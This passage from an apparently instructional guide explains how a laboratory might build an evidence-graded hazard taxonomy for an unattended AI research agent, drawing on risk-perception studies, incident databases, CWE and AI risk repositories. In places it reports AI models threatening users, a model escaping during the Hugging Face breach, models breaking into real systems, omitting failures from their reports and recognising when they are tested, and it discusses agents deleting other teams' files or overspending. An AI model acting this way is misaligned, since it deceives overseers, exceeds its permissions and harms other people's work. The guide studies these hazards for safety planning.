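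There is a good case for this caution. A law aimed at a hazard that doesn't exist costs money, is hard to repeal and takes attention away from real hazards. If policymakers act on every plausible scenario, they also have no way to choose between two scenarios that call for opposite measures.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but object that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they learn more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about subtle prejudice in how it describes people. A record with no disasters can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions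 before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

They add that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress during a 1965 debate about tobacco that it should take no action without reasonably positive evidence. They also point out that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the original version did not disclose.

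The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks. By 1965 there was a great deal of evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the industry was trying to cast doubt on it. For a capability that is a few months old, there may be very little evidence. The tobacco history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but it doesn't show whether a particular demand is unreasonable.

Casper and colleagues' practical proposal is easier to accept. They separate rules about process from rules that restrict what developers may build, and argue that governments can pass the process rules now. If companies have to register their models, document risks and report incidents, regulators will have more evidence for later decisions. Without such rules, nobody has to collect that evidence, and regulators could wait for it indefinitely.

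Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) take nearly the same position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They write that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts about a type of risk can prompt policymakers to look for ways to get evidence faster. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says in its summary of the article that policymakers should also help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a burdensome restriction needs, and what to do while waiting for it.

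Casper and colleagues had complained that the four steps in the 2024 essay were too vague to tell when they were complete. For instance, the AI Risk Repository already contained a taxonomy of risks. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, was more sympathetic, and noted that the plan to match policies to conditions resembled "if-then commitments", in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain capability. People can then debate the response early and carry it out only if there is evidence that a model has reached that capability.

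The Hugging Face breach gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so it was least likely to notice a mistake where it had judged the danger to be low. Casper and colleagues warned about something very similar. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the wider monitoring the company now requires uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company would soon run out of money or computing power if it took every suggested precaution and each one needed that much.

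OpenAI also reversed the burden of proof for Astra, a model it was then developing. It announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and it tightened its safeguards without waiting for proof.

The laboratory can avoid much of this dispute by using separate standards of evidence for listing a hazard and for responding to it. Listing a hazard takes a paragraph of writing and perhaps one more field in the logs, so a reasonable argument should be enough. Cutting the agent off from the web would make it much less useful, so the laboratory may want a test result first. Bommasani and colleagues meant their high standard for measures with large drawbacks like this one.

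It should also record where each piece of evidence came from. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) does this for public comments to US regulators, classifying the evidence people cite and their relationship to it. The study distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the choice. At the laboratory, the people who built the agent will have most of the evidence about it and the most to gain from a short list.

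### An evidence scale for the research agent

The laboratory could use four levels of evidence:

- Argued: a written scenario explains how the hazard could lead to harm, and every step is possible with the agent's actual tools and permissions.
- Shown in a test: testers have produced the behaviour somewhere it could do no damage.
- Seen in limited use: it has happened during real work under supervision, without causing harm.
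- Harm recorded: it has contributed to an incident.

"Argued" is enough for entry if someone other than the author can follow the scenario and the possible damage is more than superficial. Landwehr and colleagues used a similar standard to choose their 50 flaws. The blackmail scenario doesn't qualify because the agent can't send messages. It can go on a reserve list, with a note to add it as an entry if anyone gives the agent an email account.

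Each level has to include the name of the system that supplied the evidence, because most of the early evidence will come from other people's agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is test evidence for a hazard very like the selective summary, but the laboratory's agent may use a different model. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. The laboratory can't dismiss that hazard as speculation, even if its own agent has never tried to break into a real system.

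Suppose the laboratory also lets the agent work for one day with a researcher watching, and the researcher cancels a run that would have exceeded the spending limit. Four of the entries would then look like this:

| Hazard | Evidence so far | What would move it up | What would take it off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes other teams' files | Argued | It deletes a file it doesn't own in a test with a full disk | The administrator withdraws the permission and checks that the cluster refuses such deletions |
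| The agent leaves failures out of its summary | Shown in a test, on other models | A researcher finds an omission during supervised work, before anyone relies on the summary | The head of the laboratory decides that such summaries are acceptable, or researchers stop using them |
| The agent spends past its limit | Seen in limited use, on this agent | The laboratory has to pay for an overspend | The cluster stops any account that reaches its limit, and the agent can't change the limit |
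| The agent breaks into systems outside the laboratory | Harm recorded, with other companies' models | It is already at the top, but a test could show whether this agent does it too | The agent moves to machines with no connection to the outside |

The last column doesn't include any test in which the agent behaved well. As with the Wi-Fi reservations, a test can fail to expose a flaw that is still there. Some AI models can also tell when they are being tested, which is another reason to doubt a good result. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A clean result should therefore be recorded with its date and the model version, and the entry should stay on the list until the condition behind it is gone.

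The scale measures how much people know about a hazard, so using it to rank what to fix would be a mistake. The top level partly reflects which incidents became public, and a hazard can stay at the bottom because nobody has tested it. File deletion has the weakest evidence of the four, but the laboratory should probably deal with it first, because the administrator could withdraw the permission in a few minutes.

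## Keep news coverage from deciding what is on the list

Suppose the laboratory holds a hazard meeting a week after news of the Hugging Face breach. Everyone has read about it, so the first hazard anyone mentions is that the research agent might break into another organisation's systems. Someone searches a public database of AI incidents, which volunteers compile largely from press reports, and finds several break-ins but no case of an agent deleting a colleague's models. Someone else records the totals in a spreadsheet as "frequency". The head of the laboratory then divides the ten available days of testing in proportion to those totals, so file deletion gets none.

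The headlines influenced what people at this meeting remembered and what was in the database, which in turn influenced the totals and the testing time, even though nobody did anything foolish.

### What people remember and what newspapers print

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people judge the frequency of causes of death, because those judgments can be checked against official statistics. They made 106 pairs from 41 causes and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American, and how much more likely.

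Both groups could usually pick the deadlier of two causes when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some very large mistakes. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League's members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most students thought tornadoes killed more.

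In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. They generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Even allowing for that pattern, they overestimated deaths from floods, tornadoes and accidents, and underestimated deaths from diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis.

The researchers then read the local newspaper for every day of alternate months in 1975, 184 days in all. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes, breast cancer and tuberculosis. Suicide was more common than homicide, but the paper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides. Of eight measures, the number of deaths the paper reported was the best single predictor of which causes people overestimated or underestimated in the second experiment.

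Combs and Slovic (1979) found a similar bias in another newspaper. In a passage that *Charting Death* quotes, they report about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, and write that diseases kill almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide. However, the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used put the ratio of deaths at about 92. According to CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*, Calvin Isch recently compared media coverage with death rates and found that mainstream media still amplify sensational risks and give too little space to chronic illness.

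The evidence that newspapers distort people's sense of risk is weaker than it looks, though textbooks have made the claim for decades. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured both coverage and judgements. The media over-represented dramatic causes of death in all three, but people reliably overestimated those causes only in the 1978 data. Together, the three studies gave evidence against any tendency to overestimate them. Further analyses suggest that people judge risks more from deaths among those they know than from deaths in the news.

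The later studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur compared rankings, which can hide smaller distortions. Even so, the laboratory should not assume that its staff simply repeat what they read. However, they may have little besides the news to rely on. Most adults know somebody who has had a stroke or diabetes, but few know a researcher whose work an unattended agent has destroyed. Personal experience may therefore offset news coverage less for AI hazards than for causes of death, although none of these studies was about AI.

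The finding about newspapers is better supported than the finding about memory, so the laboratory has more reason to worry about a database built from press reports than about what people recall.

### How a news story becomes a database entry

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of harms involving AI. Contributors submit reports, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event under one incident number. By January 2025 it held 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 reports. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that the editors work mainly from public material such as press stories, legal allegations and companies' disclosures.

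An incident must involve an alleged harm or near miss and an AI system that may have played a part. The editors keep a separate class, "issues", for harms that have not yet happened or been detected, and they plan to align it with the OECD's definition of "hazards".

An entry can represent very little harm or a great deal, but counting entries gives them all the same weight. One entry covers a single fake video of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Another covers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. A third covers an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents.

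The editors have good reasons for grouping events. Reports about a car model often lack the details needed to separate one accident from another, and a chatbot could make the same mistake with thousands of people. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Paeth and colleagues point out that even the companies involved may not have the missing facts, because they logged too little or no longer have the logs.

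For the research agent, the biggest gap in the database is accidents that never become public. If the agent deleted another team's models, the laboratory would restore what it could, apologise and probably not tell the press. Fifty other laboratories could respond to the same accident in the same way, so we can infer almost nothing from the database about how often such accidents happen.

The way a journalist tells a story can also affect how people later classify it. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's incidents and rate their severity. Commentary in the original reports contributed to misclassifications, so the tool first extracts a structured list of the reported harms, then rates severity from that list alone. Spot checks suggested that the ratings for about a fifth of incidents were still one or two points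 away from a human's, and Mylius advises treating trends in the results as illustrative.

The laboratory can copy this precaution without any software. One person reads the news story and writes down what the system did, what it had access to and what was lost. Someone else, who sees only that description, rates the severity.

### When counts become a ranking

Software security experts also have trouble distinguishing fame, frequency and severity. They usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. Fall and Kadobayashi (2019) found that heavily publicised vulnerabilities often scored lower than their publicity would suggest.

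Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. It was famous and had its own logo, but it scored 5.0 under the version of CVSS then in use. The news coverage may still have been justified. The basic score covers what an attacker can do to one affected machine, and Heartbleed was alarming partly because so many machines had it. A low score for a famous flaw is a reason to check what the score leaves out.

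MITRE combines frequency and severity in its CWE Top 25, an annual ranking of the most dangerous software weaknesses. Under the formula it introduced in 2019, MITRE counts the recorded vulnerabilities that come from each weakness and works out their average CVSS score. It rescales both numbers to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them:

score = *F* × *S* × 100,

where *F* = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count), and *S* is the same calculation for average severity.

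Suppose the counts run from 1 to 4,000 and the average severities from 2 to 10. A weakness with 4,000 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 6 scores 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50. A weakness with 400 vulnerabilities and an average severity of 10 scores only about 0.1 × 1 × 100 = 10.

Researchers at NIST reported in 2020 that this formula's scores depended heavily on frequency and hardly at all on how easily attackers could exploit a weakness or how much damage they could do. This happens because a few weaknesses account for thousands of vulnerabilities each and most account for very few, while average severities are fairly close together. The researchers proposed compressing the counts by taking their logarithm twice. Even one logarithm would reverse the order in the example. The rarer weakness would have *F* = log 400 / log 4,000, or about 0.72, and would score 72 against the common one's 50.

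A better formula can't correct the counts, which, like those of Landwehr and colleagues, depend partly on where people looked. A famous flaw may prompt researchers to look for others like it, and the count would then rise even if programmers were making no more mistakes than before. If an organisation pays for more testing of a highly ranked weakness, it will probably find more cases of it, which could raise the count further. If the laboratory multiplied counts of news stories by severity, it would have both problems, with much less data.

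### Three lists of AI risks

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers warn about, the risks that researchers describe and the harms in the AI Incident Database. For developers, they used model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on Hugging Face. For researchers, they used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then contained 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. They sorted everything into the same seven categories, with a language model doing much of the work. Five of the categories show the largest relative differences:

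| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two categories are "discrimination and offensive content" and "technical failures and limitations". Together they make up 81% of the developers' warnings and 51% of the incidents.

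The developers' figures partly measure how often people copied the same warning from one model card to another, because Rao and colleagues included duplicates in the calculation. Only 14% of the cards had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates.

Rao and colleagues say experts have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation, because both are more common among the incidents than on either list of risks. But they call researchers forward-looking for listing more social and environmental harm than the database contains, since such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. Both interpretations may be correct, but the figures would look the same if researchers exaggerated slow harms and journalists favored stories about deepfakes. Rao and colleagues accept that media bias may affect the incident data, and the comparison cannot show by how much.

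In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to find those that described harm from AI. This left 12,385 articles, which they sorted into the same seven categories. They could retrieve only a minority of the articles they had identified, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so the results mainly describe freely available news.

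Priorities in the coverage differed by country. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Malicious use was the most common subject in Britain, at 38.0%. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in who would be harmed. But the research agent would have the same permissions in Johannesburg as in London, and teams in the two cities that built their lists from local papers could end up testing it for different hazards.

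In the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's politics. Discrimination and offensive content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets, as classified by a media-rating website. The articles often covered different problems. Right-wing outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. Counting these articles under one heading would hide that difference.

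The two studies seem to disagree about slow harms. Social, economic and environmental harm was the most common subject in the news sample overall, but it makes up only 4% of the incidents in a database built mostly from news. The figures aren't directly comparable, because one article can cover several subjects, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap. Journalists evidently write about these harms, but probably more often as trends than as events. An article about illustrators' falling incomes has no date, victim or particular AI system to enter in an incident record. Some of the apparent bias in the news may therefore come from the information the database requires for each incident.

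The same thing could happen to the research agent's hazards. An obvious danger of an agent that works unattended is that researchers will gradually stop checking its results. Over-reliance is in the category with the smallest share of incidents in Rao and colleagues' comparison, and in the least covered category in Allaham and colleagues' study. A laboratory that set priorities from either source would put over-reliance last.

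### Asking experts instead

The laboratory could ask experts instead of using news archives, although experts read the news too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

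The experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks each scored 3.49. False information came fifth, at 3.44, although misinformation makes up only 6% of the researchers' risks in Rao and colleagues' comparison. How often a subject appears in the literature is evidently a poor measure of how serious specialists think it is.

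Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Over-reliance and unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but twentieth for severity. People had rated severity only for risks in their own fields, but they could choose their top three from the whole list. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's fields may have come to mind because they were prominent, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

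Either explanation would be useful to the laboratory, which could ask the same two questions about the research agent. If people rank a hazard much higher for concern than for severity, they should say why. They may have read an alarming article, or the severity scale may omit something important, such as the loss of a colleague's trust.

Expert panels also have a selection problem. Some of the 272 experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more worried about them than other experts are. They may be especially worried about their own specialities, which were the only subjects they rated for severity. The panel estimated that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years.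 These estimates may be too high because domain experts tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

The severity ranking is also less firm than it seems, because a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk. At the laboratory, everyone should rate every hazard and note which ones fall within their own work. The head could then see whether only the security engineer considers break-ins the most serious hazard, or the administrator and researchers do too.

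### What news coverage is good for

Ignoring the news completely would make the laboratory depend more on developers, who have their own reasons for leaving things out and who, in Rao and colleagues' data, hardly mention malicious use. People have lost money to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone account for 15% of the recorded incidents, though the exact share may be unreliable.

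Allaham and colleagues argue that journalists can find harms that companies would rather not discuss, because they are independent of those companies and can reach the people affected. For example, reporters helped expose the Dutch benefits scandal. A risk assessment that considered only the model's technical performance could easily have missed the harm to families.

News stories also contain details that lists of risks leave out. One model card in Rao and colleagues' catalogue includes the warning that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which gives a safety team almost nothing to work with. The incident database includes a case of criminals using deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. That case has a victim, a method and a loss, so a team could write a hazard scenario from it and ask where somebody might have stopped the fraud.

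The laboratory can therefore use news to find hazards and make its scenarios more realistic. It should not use the number of stories to decide how common a hazard is or how many days to spend testing for it.

### Checks for the laboratory's list

Telling people to be careful probably won't be enough. In their last experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants what was likely to bias their estimates and asked them to avoid it, but the participants couldn't. The laboratory needs a procedure that limits the effect of headlines even on people who remember them.

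The laboratory can begin by making the list before anyone searches for news coverage. People will still remember recent news, but guide words and tables of commands make them consider every part of the agent, including the dull parts. The laboratory should date this list and lock it. One person can then search the news and incident databases and make a second list. The team should write a separate scenario for each hazard that appears only on the second list, and ask why they left it off the first.

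Each entry should also record what first suggested it: an older system, the design, a test, a colleague's worry or a news story. This origin is separate from the entry's level on the evidence scale, because a news story can suggest a hazard that testers later confirm. Several articles about one event should count as one source. The AI Incident Database has about five reports for every incident, so counting articles could easily overstate the number of incidents.

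For every entry with a famous case, the team should remove the case and check whether the scenario still passes the admission rule. Entries that pass stay on the list, and the rest go on the reserve list. The team should not remove a hazard just because it is widely discussed.

Finally, somebody should look for severe hazards that have had no coverage. The easiest way is to start from the losses that the laboratory most wants to avoid and ask how each could happen slowly, privately or without anyone noticing, since journalists are least likely to report such cases. For the research agent, the results might look like this:

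| Hazard | What first suggested it | Does it survive without a famous case? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into systems outside the laboratory | News of the Hugging Face breach | Yes: it can run code and has an internet connection |
| The agent blackmails a researcher | News of AI models attempting blackmail | No: it can't send messages |
| The agent deletes other teams' files | The administrator's note | Yes: it never had one |
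| Researchers stop checking the agent's results | The search for hazards without coverage | Yes: it never had one |

The head of the laboratory can now reallocate the ten days of testing without using the number of news stories. Break-ins still deserve some of the time. File deletion needs very little time once the administrator has withdrawn the permission. To test for over-reliance, the laboratory could put a deliberate error in one of the agent's summaries during a supervised trial and see how long it takes anyone to notice.

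## Write the categories and the rules for assigning cases to them

The laboratory now has a list of hazards with evidence levels and recorded origins. To turn the list into a taxonomy, it has to define categories and write rules that lead different people to put the same case in the same category. It can choose among three structures, depending on whether people will mainly use the taxonomy to count cases, find repairs or look for more hazards.

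### Trees, facets and multiple labels

Bishop and Bailey wanted a tree with exclusive classes, in which a series of questions leads each case to one class. The totals are easy to read because each case is counted once, so the class totals for 40 cases add up to 40. But if two people answer an early question differently, they put the same case in distant parts of the tree, as happened with the xterm flaw.

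With facets, the person classifying a case answers several independent questions about it, as Landwehr and colleagues did with how, when and where. Three questions with three possible answers each can distinguish 27 kinds of case but require only nine definitions. If two people disagree about one question, their other answers can still match. But each case takes longer to classify, and the effort is wasted on any question that nearly always has the same answer.

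In a catalogue with multiple labels, the person classifying a case attaches every entry that applies. This suits cases with several causes, and people can add new entries without rearranging the old ones. But because some cases get several labels, the percentages for the entries add up to more than 100. A thorough person will also attach more labels than a hasty one, so every entry will seem more common in the cases the thorough person classified.

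### How CWE controls its labels

CWE is a catalogue of more than 900 weaknesses, organized into hierarchies. The levels, from most abstract to most specific, are pillars, classes, bases and variants. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* tells analysts to label vulnerabilities with bases and variants wherever possible. Analysts may use a class if no base or variant is accurate.

MITRE arranges CWE's weaknesses differently for different readers and calls each arrangement a view. The research view includes every weakness, grouped under ten pillars, and suits someone looking for an unusual one. The developer view has about 400 weaknesses and is two levels deep. A third view, with about 130 weaknesses, is for public vulnerability databases, and MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes it as incomplete by design.

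In CWE, a category is a looser group of weaknesses that share a characteristic. Like a weakness, it has a number and a title, so people can easily mistake it for one. For example, a search of CWE for "XSS" (cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run code in a visitor's browser) finds both weakness 79 and category 725.

To prevent such mistakes, MITRE gives every entry one of four labels for use with real vulnerabilities: allowed, allowed after careful review of the entry's notes, discouraged, or prohibited. All categories are prohibited. According to CWE, they are informal groupings for browsing and adding up totals, not weaknesses themselves.

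The group of AI-specific weaknesses is one of these categories. If the laboratory filed the engineer's planted instruction there, the record would show that AI was involved but not what was wrong or what to repair. Filing cases under one of the laboratory's own broad headings, such as "security", would cause the same problem. The laboratory can keep such headings for navigation but mark them as unavailable for filing.

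MITRE also warns analysts that some phrases in vulnerability reports, such as "gain privileges", describe what an attacker achieves, while others, such as "missing authentication", describe a weakness. It recommends checking each classification with a colleague who has somewhat different skills. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping Guidance* has worked examples that explain the reasoning, which new analysts can imitate when a definition is not enough.

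### Buffer overflows and the Bugs Framework

Even with these controls, CWE's entries overlap and leave gaps, according to Bojanova's *Bugs Framework (BF)* (2024). The framework is NIST's attempt to describe flaws more exactly.

One of Bojanova's examples is a buffer overflow, CVE-2018-5907. A program didn't check its input, so a calculation produced a number too large to store. The number wrapped round to a wrong value, and the program then accessed memory outside the intended block. CWE has an entry for each step: improper input validation (20), integer overflow (190) and failure to stay within the bounds of a memory buffer (119). NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which assigns CWE entries to known vulnerabilities, chose 190, the middle step, although Bojanova says the root cause is the missing check.

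An analyst who agreed with Bojanova would also have to go against MITRE's advice, which discourages the use of weakness 20 because people often choose it when they know too little about a flaw to be precise. All three entries are true of this flaw, so each entry's total depends partly on where in the chain analysts stop.

Heartbleed is an example of a gap. The software read past the end of a block of memory, but the NVD classified the bug as CWE-125, which also covers reading before the start. Bojanova says the NVD had no better match. However, some such gaps may be in the short list that MITRE provides for databases rather than in CWE as a whole.

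Bojanova's remedy is to sort weaknesses by the operation that goes wrong, such as checking a value, allocating memory or writing to it. No operation belongs to two classes, so the classes cannot overlap. Each weakness has one cause, one operation and one consequence:

(cause, operation) → consequence.

The consequence of one weakness becomes the cause of the next, until the chain ends in an error that an attacker can exploit. Bojanova describes BadAlloc, a pattern that covers more than 25 similar vulnerabilities, as a chain of five weaknesses. For example, a program might request memory for 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each, or 4,294,967,300 bytes in total. The computer can only count up to 4,294,967,295 before it starts again from zero, so it calculates 4.

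| Cause | Operation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The check on the number of items is missing | Check the request | An excessive number gets through |
| The number is too large | Calculate the size in bytes | The result wraps round to 4 |
| The size is wrong | Allocate the memory | The block holds one item |
| The block is too small | Move to the next item's position | The position is outside the block |
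| The position is outside the block | Write the item | The program overwrites other data |

Only the first row contains the bug. Adding the missing check removes the vulnerability, while a repair further down only limits it. Bojanova explains in *Bugs Framework (BF) Features* that an analyst can work backwards from the failure until they reach an operation that was itself wrong.

To classify a case this precisely, the analyst has to know every step. Many public vulnerability reports don't give the whole chain, as Bojanova acknowledges, and a hazard scenario has no code to inspect. The framework also describes errors in names, data, types, addresses and sizes, so it is a poor fit for a research agent that leaves failed experiments out of its summary. Bojanova compares the framework to the periodic table and expects it to predict weaknesses that nobody has found yet, much as Krsul had hoped.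 That is more plausible for computer code, which has a limited set of operations, than for the behaviour of an AI agent.

The laboratory can still borrow the three-part form of cause, operation and consequence. An example is "The agent can't see who owns a folder, so it deletes the folder to make room, and another team loses its models." A scenario isn't ready to classify until somebody can fill in all three parts.

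### Bishop's primitive conditions

Bishop instead allowed classes to overlap. In Bishop's scheme, a vulnerability belongs to one class for each of its primitive conditions, and every condition is a yes-or-no question about a single property. "Does the flaw come from a coding fault or an environmental fault?" is a bad question because the answer may be both. Asking about each fault separately avoids the conflict.

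Splitting the question doesn't help if its terms are vague. Bishop points out that if an administrator sets up a program's environment badly, one can always say the programmer should have checked for this. "Coding fault" could then cover nearly everything, so Bishop rejects the term. Like Aslam, Bishop also excludes the motives of whoever caused a flaw, partly because knowing them doesn't help to discover new flaws.

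The fingerd flaw shows how such a description could work. The program had room for a name of 512 characters. An attacker sent 536, and the last 24 overwrote the record of where the computer should continue when it had finished reading. The computer continued with the attacker's own commands, which were in the first 512. An analyst could record three conditions:

- the program accepts more input than it has room for;
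- the space for input is next to the record of where to continue;
- the computer will run input as instructions.

The first and third conditions describe the same flaw, first in terms of the program and then in terms of the operating system. Both are true, so nobody has to choose between them.

Bishop criticises the older schemes for giving a flaw more than one class, but accepts several classes in the new one. These positions are consistent because the new scheme requires a unique answer to each question rather than a unique class for each flaw.

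The main disadvantage is that sets of conditions are hard to summarise, since ten yes-or-no questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But counting how many flaws need a single condition is still useful. If 30 of 40 flaws need the same condition, one repair that removes it would prevent all 30, even though those flaws also need other conditions.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) used facets for causes and a two-level list for kinds of harm. They built each scheme by sorting a sample of risks into a published framework, changing whatever didn't work and repeating the process. By March 2026 the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

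For causes, they began with a 2016 taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which asks whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether this happened on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently. That gives eight combinations. The coders found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include both intent and timing, and after three rounds they had three facets:

| Facet | Possible answers |
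|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action caused the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent: was the outcome expected? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing: when does the risk occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

Each risk gets exactly one answer per facet, but "other" covers several kinds of case. After the first round, the coders wanted to separate vague descriptions from risks that involved something besides humans and AI (one document mentioned aliens). The final version combines these again under "other", which for the "entity" facet also includes risks that arise from people and AI interacting. About 21% of the coded risks are in "other" for entity, and a reader can't tell from that total how many were interactions and how many were badly described.

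Slattery and colleagues used the six areas in Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy of language model risks as their first domains of harm. They then coded 100 risks. Many of those that didn't fit concerned security holes, technical failures or poor governance, so they added a seventh domain for the safety and limitations of AI systems. They also added subdomains to other domains. After coding another 100 risks, they reworded the categories to cover more than language models. After coding the remaining 577, they created separate subdomains for AI systems that pursue their own goals and AI systems that have dangerous capabilities. This brought the total to 23 subdomains, and the current version has a 24th for risks from interactions between AI systems.

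Slattery and colleagues saved time by starting from an existing framework, but they accept that it also imposed a particular view of the risks. Six of their seven domains still closely resemble Weidinger's areas.

Slattery and colleagues say the subdomains are not mutually exclusive, since a risk such as AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use. They put each such risk in the single most relevant subdomain. But *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same subdomains as "designed to be mutually exclusive", even though several people worked on both papers.

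The second paper uses the subdomains to label passages from company documents. A passage can have several labels, which may only mean that it mentions several risks, but one example suggests that the subdomains overlap. Intel warns that people can manipulate language models into producing misinformation, phishing emails and other tricks. Saeri and colleagues label this passage as fraud, but another reader could reasonably have added the disinformation subdomain. If coders choose only the most relevant subdomain, each record gets one label, but the definitions still overlap and two coders may disagree about which subdomain is most relevant.

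The subdomains also describe different kinds of things. Fraud is something people do, a dangerous capability is a property of an AI system, and governance failure is a condition that lets either go unchecked. A single scam with a cloned voice could involve all three. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) criticizes AI taxonomies in general for listing "dataset bias" (a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause) as if they were the same kind of entry.

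The laboratory could use the repository to check for missing hazards, but its facets would not suit the research agent. Nearly all the agent's hazards occur after deployment, so sorting them by timing would put almost all of them in one category. Intent would be hard to classify when the agent deletes a folder on purpose but does not expect this to destroy another team's work.

### How finely to divide

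Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, base the size of a category on how they would assess the risks in it. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together. Their taxonomy has 70 subcategories in ten categories.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues don't seem to apply the rule strictly. One of their risks is that a model leaks personal information. The model may reveal something a user typed in earlier, or it may repeat something from its training data. These leaks need different tests and have different severity scales. Leaking user input gets the worst rating when it happens in 60% of trials, while leaking training data gets it at 30%, because people at least know what they have typed. The taxonomy still treats both as mechanisms of one risk, which seems reasonable because they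 lead to the same harm. This suggests that the rule works better as a guide than as a definition.

They also include an empty slot in the taxonomy for a mechanism they have no test for yet, in which one customer's information reaches another customer. Anyone classifying the hazards of a new capability will have many empty slots, which at least remind people that tests are missing.

### Checking coverage with free labels

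People who write categories tend to see every case in terms of them. One way to counter this is to have someone who hasn't seen the categories label the cases in their own words, and then compare those labels with the categories.

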